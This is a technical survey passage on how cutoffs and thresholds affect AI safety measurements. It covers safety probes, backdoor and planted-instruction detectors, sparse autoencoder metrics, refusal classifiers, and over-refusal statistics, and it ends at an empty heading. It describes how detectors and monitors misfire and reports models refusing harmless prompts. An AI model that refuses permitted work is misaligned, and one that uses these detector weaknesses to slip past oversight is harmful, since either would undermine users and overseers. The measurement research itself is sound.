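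If the scores still separate harmful from benign inputs, resetting the threshold on the new data usually restores the target error rate. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved probes for vision-language models from one dataset to another. The target false-positive rate was 5%, but the old thresholds gave rates of up to 79% on one model and 67% on another. Thresholds reset on benign examples from the second dataset met the study's criterion in every configuration.

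*SpecGuard* (2026) explains this kind of drift. It detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts the next words that a helper model proposes. Acceptance is normally high for structured tasks such as mathematics and code, where the next word is easy to predict, and lower and more variable for summaries. A threshold set on one kind of task is therefore wrong for another, although triggered prompts still had unusually low acceptance on average in all four sources tested.

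A new threshold can't help if harmless and harmful inputs get the same scores. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) ran a detector of planted instructions on difficult harmless inputs and found that 62.8% of them scored at most 0.1, while 32.1% scored at least 0.9. The high-scoring inputs look like confident detections, so a cutoff high enough to let them through would also let through most attacks. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a similar problem with harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. At thresholds carried over from other data, its main probes blocked most of these harmless requests, and alternative classifiers that blocked fewer of them missed many harmful requests.

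Traffic from the same source can also drift. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), thresholds set on a service's early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without an attack.

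## Sensitivity studies of cutoffs in sparse autoencoder metrics

A researcher who trains a larger sparse autoencoder on the same language model usually evaluates it with the old cutoffs, so a change in the result can come from the dictionary, the cutoffs or both.

### What researchers count

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative results to zero:

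f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of f belongs to one feature, and a feature is active if its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its entry in f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

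Nobody has a list of the correct features for a real language model, so researchers count features with good or bad properties.

| Count | What it means | What the cutoff applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | A feature points almost the same way as a known true feature, or as a feature from another dictionary | Cosine similarity |
| Duplicated | Two features in one dictionary point almost the same way | Cosine similarity |
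| Dead | A feature is never active on the test data | The amount of test data |
| Absorbed | A narrow feature does a general feature's work on some inputs | Several quantities |

The number of tokens tested acts as a cutoff in the count of dead features. A feature that is active on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead in a test of 1 million tokens and about a 14% chance in a test of 20 million. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 20 million tokens for language models. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more rare features, so they need longer tests.

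### The three constants of the absorption metric

Absorption is a side effect of training for sparsity. The word "short" should activate both a general feature for "starts with S" and a narrow feature for "short". The autoencoder can save one activation by adding the S direction to the narrow feature and keeping the general one silent on that word. *A is for Absorption* proves that this always pays in a simple case. If the two concepts occur together with probability p and the general one occurs alone with probability q, the sparsity penalty is proportional to

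p(2 − δ) + q

where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, so training pushes δ upwards.

The paper found a feature in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction.

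To measure how often this happens, the paper uses the following procedure for each letter:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe to recognise words that start with the letter.
2. Find the dictionary features that detect the letter. Start with the best one, and keep adding features as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate features for "L" and "l".
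3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
4. For each word, estimate how much the model's preference for the right letter would drop if each active feature were set to zero. The preference is the right letter's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of the other letters.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.

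The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The paper's constants were chosen by inspecting data, and its worked examples come from Gemma-2-2B. The metric was then also applied to dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Constant | Value | Range the paper considers suitable | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | A real split typically adds about 0.08, and further features add less than 0.01 |
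| Cosine with the probe | 0.025 | Above 0 and below 0.05 | It only filters out obviously unrelated features before the slower step 4 |
| Lead in effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | In a typical case, the absorbing feature has an effect above 6 and all others are well below 0.5 |

The paper describes these values as rough midpoints of ranges that give similar results, but it does not report absorption rates at the ends of those ranges. Its argument for the last constant is convincing for clear cases, since any cutoff between 0.5 and 3.0 separates an effect of 6 from one below 0.5. A different cutoff would reclassify words with leads such as 0.7 or 2, and the paper does not report how many of these there are.

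The lead is also measured in logits, whose scale can differ between models. If zeroing a feature typically had a quarter of the effect it has in Gemma-2-2B, a cutoff of 1.0 would be as strict as a cutoff of 4.0 on Gemma, which is outside the suggested range. The cosine cutoff is a weak filter at Gemma's width, but it matters less here because the feature must also have the largest effect by a clear margin.

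The effect of the 0.03 cutoff could depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose the features found so far catch 80% of the words that start with S and raise no false alarms. A new feature must then catch about another 5% of the S words to raise F1 by 0.03. A larger dictionary may split the concept into narrower features that each catch 3%. These would fail the test in step 2, and their words would become candidates for absorption. The paper reports higher absorption rates in wider dictionaries, and part of that increase could be feature splitting counted as absorption. Absorption rates at F1 cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.05 would help to show whether it is.

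The metric can also read zero for a reason unrelated to the dictionary. From about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model has already copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. Setting a feature to zero at the word's position then has almost no effect, so no word can reach the required lead. The paper therefore applies the metric only through layer 17 and says that absorption probably continues in later layers. Anyone who applies the metric to another model first has to find the layer where this copying has happened.

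An appendix suggests replacing step 4 with the share of the activation's component along the probe's direction that comes from one feature. This share does not depend on the scale of the logits and works at every layer. Other variants let several features absorb a concept together, or let the general feature stay weakly active. But each variant needs a new cutoff, and the paper says the number of absorbing features to allow is hard to choose in a principled way. SAEBench, a later public benchmark, also tests for absorption, so the choice between these variants matters beyond the original paper.

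### A recovery rate near zero

Researchers know the correct features in artificial data, so they can count how many a dictionary recovers. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, placed 256 true features in random directions in a 64-dimensional space. The average number of features active at a time was at most eight. In some pairs, one feature could be active only if the other was, which is the condition that causes absorption.

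Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, 20 in each of ten settings. A true feature counted as recovered if a learned feature had a cosine of at least 0.95 with it, and each learned feature could match only one true feature. The average share of the 256 true features recovered ranged from zero to 3.6% across the settings, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

The table shows the six settings in which half the pairs were nested in this way. The last two columns use the learned feature closest to each true feature.

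| Features in the dictionary | Sparsity penalty | Recovered at 0.95 | Best cosine of at least 0.90 | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.472 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.512 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.572 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 9.0% | 0.727 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.584 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 3.6% | 13.4% | 0.712 |

Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 features at the same penalty multiplied the recovery rate by about 36. In the same dictionaries, the share at the looser cutoff of 0.90 only slightly more than doubled, and the median best cosine rose by about a quarter. When a cutoff is far out in the tail of the distribution, a moderate improvement multiplies the share that passes it many times over, just as a small shift in scores multiplies the number of alarms at a strict threshold.

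The measures can rank dictionaries differently. With a penalty of 0.01, the median best cosine is higher than with 0.0001, but fewer true features have a close match. In another test, Plascencia kept the setting with a penalty of 0.003 but trained on small random batches instead of all the data at once. The median rose from 0.727 to 0.739, while the number of features above 0.95 fell from about one per run to about one in every four runs.

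A random baseline helps to show how much of the near-zero recovery rate comes from the cutoff. If all 256 learned features pointed in random directions, the median best cosine would be about 0.34, and almost none would reach 0.90. With 512 random features, the median would be about 0.37. The trained dictionaries scored 0.47 to 0.73, so they had clearly learned something about the true directions. Doubling the dictionary also raised the score by much more than chance would, but none of this progress is visible in a recovery rate of zero.

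But the strict cutoff only partly explains the near-zero recovery. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees, while the medians correspond to 43 to 62 degrees. At a cutoff of 0.70, the median true feature would count as recovered in two of the ten settings, but few people would call a direction 45 degrees away the same feature. Training for twice as long hardly changed the median. Most of these dictionaries' features do not match the true ones, and the cutoff mainly affects how large the differences between dictionaries appear.

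Plascencia also reports that the learned features were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true ones. This comparison counts every activation above 0.00000001, so an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 1.5. Some of the excess activations could therefore be negligible, which makes the ratio weaker as separate evidence of failure.

The result also depends on the artificial data. Choi and colleagues also used four true features per dimension, but with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. A standard autoencoder matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.98. When they raised the number of true and learned features to 12,288, the average fell to 0.37, and a TopK autoencoder's fell to 0.18. A random dictionary of that size would have best cosines of about 0.14, so the TopK dictionary had learned very little.

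### The jump in "activated concepts"

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for features related to nine subjects, such as physics and law, in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, but the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

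They trained a dictionary of 512 features on the 12-billion-parameter model's activations for exam questions. A language model then labeled each feature, and they kept labels with an F1 score above 0.9 on a test of ten questions, five of which activated the feature. With so few questions, a label passes only if it is perfect (1.00) or has a single false alarm (0.91). A label that misses one of the five activating questions scores 0.89 and fails. The cutoff affects which concepts enter the study, but it can't cause the jump on its own, because the concepts are the same for every model.

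To study the smaller models, the paper rotates each model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible, then applies the same TopK dictionary. Its k is 1, so only the feature with the strongest response survives on each question. In the labeling step, a feature fires if its surviving value is above zero. The paper does not state how many questions a feature must fire on before its concept counts as activated.

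A rule of this kind could turn a gradual change into a jump. Suppose that on chemistry questions in one model, a chemistry feature reaches 0.90 and a general feature reaches 1.00, so the chemistry feature never fires. If the chemistry feature reaches 1.05 in the next model and the general feature stays at 1.00, the chemistry feature fires on all of those questions, although its response rose by only 17%. Many concepts could appear at once if the same general feature had been exceeding them all.

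There is no direct evidence that this happened. Sawmya and colleagues tried other values of k when they designed the dictionary, but they compared only label quality and did not repeat the comparison of model sizes. They write the encoder without an added constant, so making all of a model's activations ten times larger would leave the same feature in first place. A change in overall scale therefore can't explain the jump.

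The quality of the rotation is another possible cause. Sawmya and colleagues checked whether the angles between pairs of questions were similar in the small and large models. The correlation was 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from 410 million parameters and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. This suggests something real changes near the jump. However, a small model might store the same concepts in a different arrangement, which a dictionary made for the largest model would not detect. The percentage would then measure resemblance to the largest model instead of knowledge.

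The measure also appears volatile during training. In the largest model, the share of activated concepts rose by 17.5 percentage points between 10,000 and 20,000 training steps, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 and then rose by 55.9 points. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model was reorganising its features or that training had temporarily become less effective. A rule that counts only first places could also produce such swings. Reporting how far each feature was from first place would test this explanation, and training a separate dictionary on each model would test the effect of the rotation.

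### Scores that mix direction and length

Whether a feature is active also depends on how the encoder calculates its score. The usual score, before adding the constant, is the inner product of the feature's weights w and the activation x:

|w| · |x| · cos(w, x)

Doubling the length of x without changing its direction doubles this score. If w has length 1, an activation of length 10 whose cosine with w is 0.5 scores 5. An activation of length 50 whose cosine with w is 0.1 also scores 5, so no cutoff on this score can separate the two.

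Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a poor fit for models that normalise activations before each layer reads them. They make w length 1 and replace the inner product with

c · |x|ᵃ · cos(w, x)

where training chooses the constant c and the exponent a. An exponent of 1 gives the usual score, and an exponent of 0 gives a pure cosine. With one exponent for all features, training settled on about 0.26. An activation ten times as long then gets 1.8 times the score instead of ten times. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none was above 0.5.

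On Qwen3-8B, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as the usual kind, but their single best feature was much better at classifying texts. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 81% with separate exponents and 67% with the usual score.

Naihin and Stambler explain the gap with a count that has its own cutoffs. They call two features matched if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.7 and their directions have a cosine above 0.7. Only 13.4% of the live features in the usual dictionary had a match in the new one, and the paper describes the rest as mainly detecting length. The count alone does not support that description, because about 85% of the new dictionary's features had no match either. Better evidence is that the longest quarter of activations accounted for 86% of the activity of the usual dictionary's unmatched features.

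Cosine scoring does not always do better. A language model judged about a fifth of the features interpretable in each kind of dictionary. The usual score did better at detecting sentiment, and cosine scoring lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. When Naihin and Stambler randomly rescaled the length of activations, reconstruction worsened more with cosine scoring than with the usual score.

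### Stability that came from the starting point

Two training runs on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries, so researchers measure how well the features agree. In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal sparse autoencoders, which restrict each feature to a weighted average of typical activations, and reported that this makes the dictionaries more stable.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace that gain to the starting point. They compared two runs by pairing their features one to one and averaging the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), so lower values mean better agreement. The archetypal runs began with identical dictionaries, so this distance was zero before training. Brzozowski and Chung therefore started runs of a standard autoencoder from identical dictionaries too.

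| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance on image model DINOv2 | Distance on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Standard | Shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The archetypal restriction made agreement between runs worse when the standard and archetypal autoencoders had a shared start. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, both kinds started from random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to the nearest feature in the other run was about 0.17 for the standard autoencoder and 0.35 for the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung tested one layer of one small language model and one class of images, and they didn't vary the training settings, so the restriction might help elsewhere.

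They also found that the large component that activations often share distorts the measure. The typical activations used as starting points on Pythia-160M had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this to 0.002.

A shared average component loosens a low match cutoff more than a high one. Suppose the component makes up 36.2% of each vector's squared length. Two features whose remaining parts have a cosine of c then have a total cosine of 0.362 + 0.638c. They pass a cutoff of 0.70 if c is at least about 0.53, and a cutoff of 0.95 if c is at least about 0.92. The same cutoff would therefore not give comparable counts for two models with different average components, unless the researcher subtracts the means first.

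### Measures that depend less on one cutoff

One way to avoid counting negligible activations is to weight each activation by its size. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, add up the values of the active features and divide by the largest. If three features have values of 2, 2 and 1 and twenty others have values of 0.01, a simple count gives 23. The weighted measure gives

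(2 + 2 + 1 + 20 × 0.01) / 2 = 2.6

Multiplying every value by ten does not change the measure, and a tiny activation barely affects it. On artificial data, the measure was close to the true number of active features, while the simple count was too high. Applying it to Plascencia's dictionaries would show whether the extra activations are large enough to matter.

The weighted measure also saturates. It tracked the true number of active features only up to about 20, then levelled off. A single very large value can also pull it far below the true count. For example, ten active features give 1.09 if nine have a value of 1 and one has a value of 100. Deng and colleagues preferred a related measure that adds a penalty for poor reconstruction, because it was more stable across training settings.

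For matched features, a researcher can report the average best cosine instead of the share above a cutoff. This equals the share averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. Suppose two true features have best cosines of 0.4 and 0.8. Both pass every cutoff up to 0.4, one passes between 0.4 and 0.8, and neither passes above that. The average share is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is also the average of the two cosines. If only cutoffs between 0.7 and 0.95 matter, averaging the share over that range gives a smoother result than any single cutoff and ignores weak resemblance.

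An average can still be misleading, because a dictionary that recovers half the features perfectly and half with a cosine of 0.5 has the same average as one that recovers every feature with a cosine of 0.75. Duplicate features can also raise the average. Choi and colleagues compared two versions of a method that calculates the best activations for each input separately instead of using an encoder, one with a penalty for similar features and one without.

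| Model | Penalty for similar features | Agreement between runs | Duplicated features out of 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images) | No | 0.85 | 5,564 |
| CLIP (images) | Yes | 0.78 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | No | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| Pythia-160M | Yes | 0.81 | 0 |

Agreement here is the average cosine between paired features, so the version full of duplicates looks better. Choi and colleagues then removed duplicates and recalculated agreement at several cosine cutoffs for what counts as a duplicate. Agreement fell for the version without the penalty but stayed high for the other. Using several cutoffs means the conclusion does not depend on one arbitrary definition of a duplicate.

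Baselines give these numbers a scale. Deng and colleagues ran their sparsity measure on random Gaussian data and found that the token embeddings of real language models scored much lower, as expected if the embeddings are sparse. Choi and colleagues grouped similar features into clusters and compared the clusters from different training runs. Clustering the same dictionary twice gives slightly different groups, so they set the top of the scale, a score of 1, at the agreement between two such clusterings. On CLIP, the score was 1 with about 192 features per cluster and 0.88 with three.

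## Refusal and moderation classifiers checked against human labels

Researchers often need to count how many of a model's replies are refusals. The easiest way is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply's score is the number of listed phrases it contains, and the threshold for a refusal is one. The list is based on refusals its writers had seen, so when newer models decline in other words, the search can miss those refusals and still return a percentage with no sign of the error.

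The refusal rate is the share of replies that contain a listed phrase, and some tests of attacks count every other reply to a harmful request as a successful attack. Each refusal that contains no listed phrase therefore lowers the measured refusal rate and, in those tests, raises the measured attack-success rate.

### Phrase lists that undercount and overcount

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, checked the 31 phrases that come with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They sampled 200 replies from 32 models, and two annotators agreed after discussion that 94 were refusals. The list flagged 57 replies, of which 53 were refusals, a precision of 93.0%. It missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly, so its recall (the share of refusals it found) was only 56.4%. Counting every unflagged reply as an answer would give an answer rate of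 71.5%, compared with 53% by the annotators' labels.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found the opposite error. They studied prompts that students sent to three models while defending computer systems in a competition, and detected refusals with regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match several wordings. Three of the authors labelled 200 replies. The detector flagged 50.0% of these as refusals, while the majority label was "refusal" for 35.0%. The detector and the majority label agreed on 80.0% of replies, which implies 35 false alarms and five missed refusals.

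The detector's patterns include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. In the study's main findings, measured refusal rates were highest for tasks such as system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), and 2.72 times as high for prompts with words like "exploit" as for other prompts. Some of these differences may come from the detector. Campbell and colleagues consider the patterns valid in direction, but they don't report the detector's errors separately for each kind of task.

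Punctuation can make a filter miss refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for decisions about people, for example on housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, on 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. But 20 of the refusals about North Koreans had a curly apostrophe in "can't", and the filter's original search pattern had a straight one. Without a correction, the filter would have found only 38 refusals about North Koreans, and the ratio would have been 1.15.

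### Why the error can reverse a ranking

Let r be the true share of refusals among a model's replies, and let t and f be the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, with refusals as the positives. The measured refusal rate is

t · r + f · (1 − r)

If a model refuses a share r of requests, false alarms add f · (1 − r) to the measured refusal rate and missed refusals subtract (1 − t) · r. The HarmBench phrases caught 56.4% of refusals (t) and wrongly flagged 3.8% of other replies (f), so the errors cancel when about 8% of replies are refusals. A model that refuses 2% of requests would be measured at 4.8%, and one that refuses 60% would be measured at 35%. With Campbell and colleagues' patterns, the errors cancel only at about 79%, so the detector would overcount refusals for most models.

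As long as t is larger than f, the ranking can reverse only if these rates differ between models. If they were the same for every model, the measured gap between two models would be the true gap multiplied by t − f, so it would shrink but keep its direction.

They do differ, according to Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models. Two judge models from other companies labelled the replies, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both agreed.

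| Model | Refusal rate by phrase matching | Refusal rate by the judges | Jordan's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 32.8% | 20.9% | It often opens with a refusal phrase, then answers |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 7.0% | 11.5% | It opens refusals conversationally |

Matching widened the measured gap in refusal rates between GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 from 9.4 to 25.8 percentage points. This could not happen if matching had the same false-positive and false-negative rates for both models. If the judges are right, matching wrongly flagged at least 15% of GPT-5 mini's non-refusals and missed at least 39% of Opus 5's refusals.

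Matching happens to rank these two models correctly. But suppose one model words its replies like GPT-5 mini and refuses 12% of requests, while another words them like Opus 5 and refuses 20%. Even at those minimum error rates, matching would put the refusal rate at about 25% for the first model and 12% for the second. In a test of attacks, the model that refuses more would look easier to attack.

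The judges also make mistakes. Jordan hand-labelled 100 replies, chosen mainly from cases where errors seemed likely. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and their shared label matched Jordan's on 81. In seven of the other eight, they called an answer a refusal. The true refusal rates may therefore be a little lower than the judged ones, which would make the overcount for GPT-5 mini larger and the undercount for Opus 5 smaller.

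### Language models as refusal judges

Judge models can assess the whole reply. Quan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which received only instructions, and the SORRY-Bench judge, a Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels, on their 200 replies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared the majority vote of three judges with the labels of three annotators on 50 replies from five models. *DDOR* (2026) used the smallest version of the moderation model Qwen3Guard and checked it against three experts' labels on 400 replies.

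| Detector | Audit | Refusals flagged | Other replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 phrases | Quan and colleagues | 53 of 94 | 4 of 106 |
| Regular expressions | Campbell and colleagues | 65 of 70 | 35 of 130 |
| GPT-4o | Quan and colleagues | 84 of 94 | 2 of 106 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | Quan and colleagues | 87 of 94 | 13 of 106 |
| Two judges, where they agreed | Jordan | 59 of 60 | 7 of 29 |
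| Majority of three judges | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 20 of 20 | 5 of 30 |
| Qwen3Guard | *DDOR* | 194 of 194 | 6 of 206 |

The judges missed few refusals, and all except GPT-4o erred mostly by labeling answers as refusals. Some of these replies are also hard for people to classify. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the annotators split two to one on all five replies where the panel disagreed with their majority.

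These figures depend on how researchers chose the samples. In the samples for *Refusal-Gated Decoding* and *DDOR*, the detector had flagged half the replies. The SORRY-Bench judge also flagged exactly 100 of the 200 replies in its sample, but only about 20% of replies in the full test. In its sample, 87% of flagged replies and 7% of unflagged ones were refusals. If those rates hold in the full test, the judge finds about 75% of refusals there, compared with 92.6% in the sample. The phrase list's recall comes from the same sample, so it may also differ in the full test.

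The same issue affects how to interpret Campbell and colleagues' audit. Their detector flagged 12.2% of all replies in the study but 50% of the audited ones, so the audit probably did not use a simple random sample. If they drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, then 65% of flagged replies and 5% of unflagged ones were refusals, and the true rate in the full data would be about 12.3%. The detector's false positives and missed refusals would almost cancel, even though Campbell and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds. This estimate is rough because the 5% is based on only five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

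### Judges that fit some models better than others

A judge can be accurate on most models and badly wrong on a few. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a phrase search followed by a small Gemma judge to identify refusals from 26 models. A further screen flagged 36.5% of the 218,901 replies labelled as refusals by the judge as probably not refusals. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 500 replies. They confirmed 123 of the 138 flagged as mislabelled and disputed none of the 345 classified as clear refusals.

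These errors mostly affected one model, FANAR-1.9B, which tends to write long, hedged, off-topic replies. After the correction, the paper's "tax", a measure of the downside of safety training, fell from 20.5% to 1.9% for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3% to 11.6% for Aya-Expanse-8B. An average error rate over all 26 models would not have shown that FANAR-1.9B's original result was almost entirely an artefact.

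A classifier trained on one model's replies carries a similar risk. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, trained a refusal classifier on labelled replies from Qwen, then applied it unchanged to Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan. The classifier flagged 29.5% of Qwen's replies as refusals, compared with 24.5% for a list of opening phrases. Liu and colleagues checked 100 replies that only the classifier had flagged, and 98 were refusals.

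That check supports using the classifier rather than the phrase list on Qwen. It doesn't measure how many refusals both methods miss, or how well the classifier works on the other three models. Liu and colleagues chose a single classifier so that every model would face the same criterion, but warn that it may be less sensitive to some models' phrasing. Measured refusal rates on first attempts ranged from about 7% for DeepSeek to nearly 50% for Hunyuan. Phrasing alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could explain smaller ones.

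Their counting rule could amplify such differences, because a prompt counts as refused only if the classifier flags all three replies to it. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of one model's refusals and 80% of another's, and its misses are independent. On prompts that both models always refuse, the measured refusal rates would be 86% and 51%.

### When phrase matching is good enough

Phrase matching costs almost nothing, and the same list always gives the same result on the same text. Quan and colleagues had about 20,000 replies to classify and rejected GPT-4o as too expensive, even though it was the most accurate detector they tested. Researchers can also publish a phrase list in full, whereas a company may change or withdraw a judge model it hosts.

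Matching is also accurate on some sets of replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for the moderation model WildGuard. This comparison leaves out replies on which the annotators disagreed, and the paper's examples of these are partial answers. In another dataset, Kashif and colleagues confirmed as refusals 63 of the 67 replies their filter flagged, although only one person checked them. All four false alarms had the phrase in the middle of a substantive answer, while all 54 replies that began with the phrase were refusals. A rule that checks only the start of a reply would therefore have worked well on that data, but it would fail on GPT-5 mini, which often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers.

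The best results come from narrow settings. *RULE* (2025) trains a model to refuse questions about certain topics and reports that its patterns matched human labels in over 95% of cases sampled from training. The patterns also supply the training signal, so training rewards the model for refusing in words that match them. They count "I'm not sure about that" as a refusal, which makes sense for this purpose but would be wrong in many other tests. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) checked replies to unanswerable questions for words such as "undefined" and "no solution", and an audit of 4,500 rows found four false positives. The paper still replaced the word list with a rubric that uses a language model.

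Matching is therefore reasonable when the models refuse in a few known wordings, replies clearly refuse or clearly answer, and someone has checked both flagged and unflagged replies from each model. It is poorly suited to ranking models from different developers unless the gaps between models are much larger than the matching errors.

The errors also matter less if a later step examines the content of the reply. In Quan and colleagues' test, a reply counted toward the final risk score only if it also passed separate content checks. They simulated the SORRY-Bench judge's errors 10,000 times, and the final score changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. A refusal mistaken for an answer usually contained nothing that the later checks would count. That should also protect the score from refusals that a phrase list misses, though Quan and colleagues did not run this simulation for the list.

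### Refusals that the model did not write

Some refusals come from a separate filter that the provider runs alongside the model. Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of Jordan's 7,664 prompts before or during Opus 5's reply, and Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from test sets whose makers consider the prompts harmless. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter would account for most of a reported refusal rate of 23.6%.

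Jordan identified the blocks from stop reasons and error codes, which a search of the reply text would miss. If a blocked request produces an empty reply, a simple matcher finds no refusal phrase and counts the reply as an answer. On HarmBench, the filter blocked 34.6% of prompts to Opus 5 and the model refused 59.7%, so the results depend heavily on how blocked prompts are counted.

| Treatment of blocked prompts | Opus 5's refusal rate on HarmBench |
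|---|---|
| Count them as answers | 59.7% |
| Leave them out | 91.3% |
| Count them as refusals | 94.3% |

Opus 5 would have the lowest refusal rate of the six models at 59.7%. At 94.3%, it would match GPT-5 mini, which had no blocked prompts. The apparent success rate of harmful requests would fall from 40.3% to 5.7% with no difference in what users received. A provider could also cause a similar change by updating only its filter.

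### Over-refusal tests that now read near zero

Over-refusal tests contain harmless prompts that look harmful, so a low refusal rate is good. Some older tests have saturated. Jordan's six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 prompts, or one to seven prompts per model. No model refused more than 1.7% of the prompts in OKTest or CoCoNot, and four of the six refused none of CoCoNot's 149 prompts.

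The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, so their low rates on XSTest don't show that they have stopped refusing harmless requests. The models' ranking can also differ between the two sets. GPT-5 mini refused seven XSTest prompts and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 refused four, but Haiku 4.5 refused more of FalseReject, 45.2% compared with 36.7%. With a refusal limit of, say, 5% on XSTest, all six models would now pass, and the result would not reveal their higher refusal rates on FalseReject.

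Phrase matching is especially unreliable when refusals are this rare. At the false-positive rate Quan and colleagues measured for the HarmBench phrases, it would wrongly flag about nine of 250 replies as refusals, more than any of the six models actually refused. Old test sets can still be useful for checking other tools. XSTest revealed false alarms in Shire and Kim's probes, which classify the prompt regardless of whether the model would answer it.

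### Scores from hosted moderation services

Many developers send text to another company's moderation service. The service returns a score for each category of harm, and the developer chooses a cutoff. The company can then update its model while the developer's code, cutoff and users all stay the same.

A mirrored copy of OpenAI's moderation guide announces continuous upgrades to the underlying model and warns that custom policies based on category scores "may need recalibration over time". The service also returns a true-or-false flag for each category. OpenAI can adjust the rule behind that flag when it updates the model, but not a cutoff that exists only in a customer's code. OpenAI's own guide names the model "omni-moderation-latest", which doesn't specify a version, so a developer who logs only this name has no record of which version produced a score.

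Retraining a classifier can also change research results. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied the Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that its developers frequently retrain. When they rescored the models in HELM, a large public benchmark, with a newer version of the API, the ranking of widely used models changed.

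If a classifier update raised every text's score by the same amount, a ranking of models by average score would stay the same. A ranking by the share of texts above a cutoff could still change, because some models have more texts just below the cutoff than others. Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that studies that compared new models' toxicity scores with scores inherited from earlier work may have inaccurate findings. Scoring all the texts with the same version of the classifier avoids the problem, but only if the earlier researchers saved the texts as well as the scores.

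## Developers' and evaluators' reports on pass marks in capability tests

Developers also apply thresholds to whole models. Before releasing a new model, a company may test it on tasks in areas such as virology, hacking or AI research and compare each score with a pass mark. The results help the company decide which safety precautions the model needs. The tasks and marks often stay the same while the models improve, so a mark that once separated more capable models from less capable ones can stop doing so.

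### Rule-out tests

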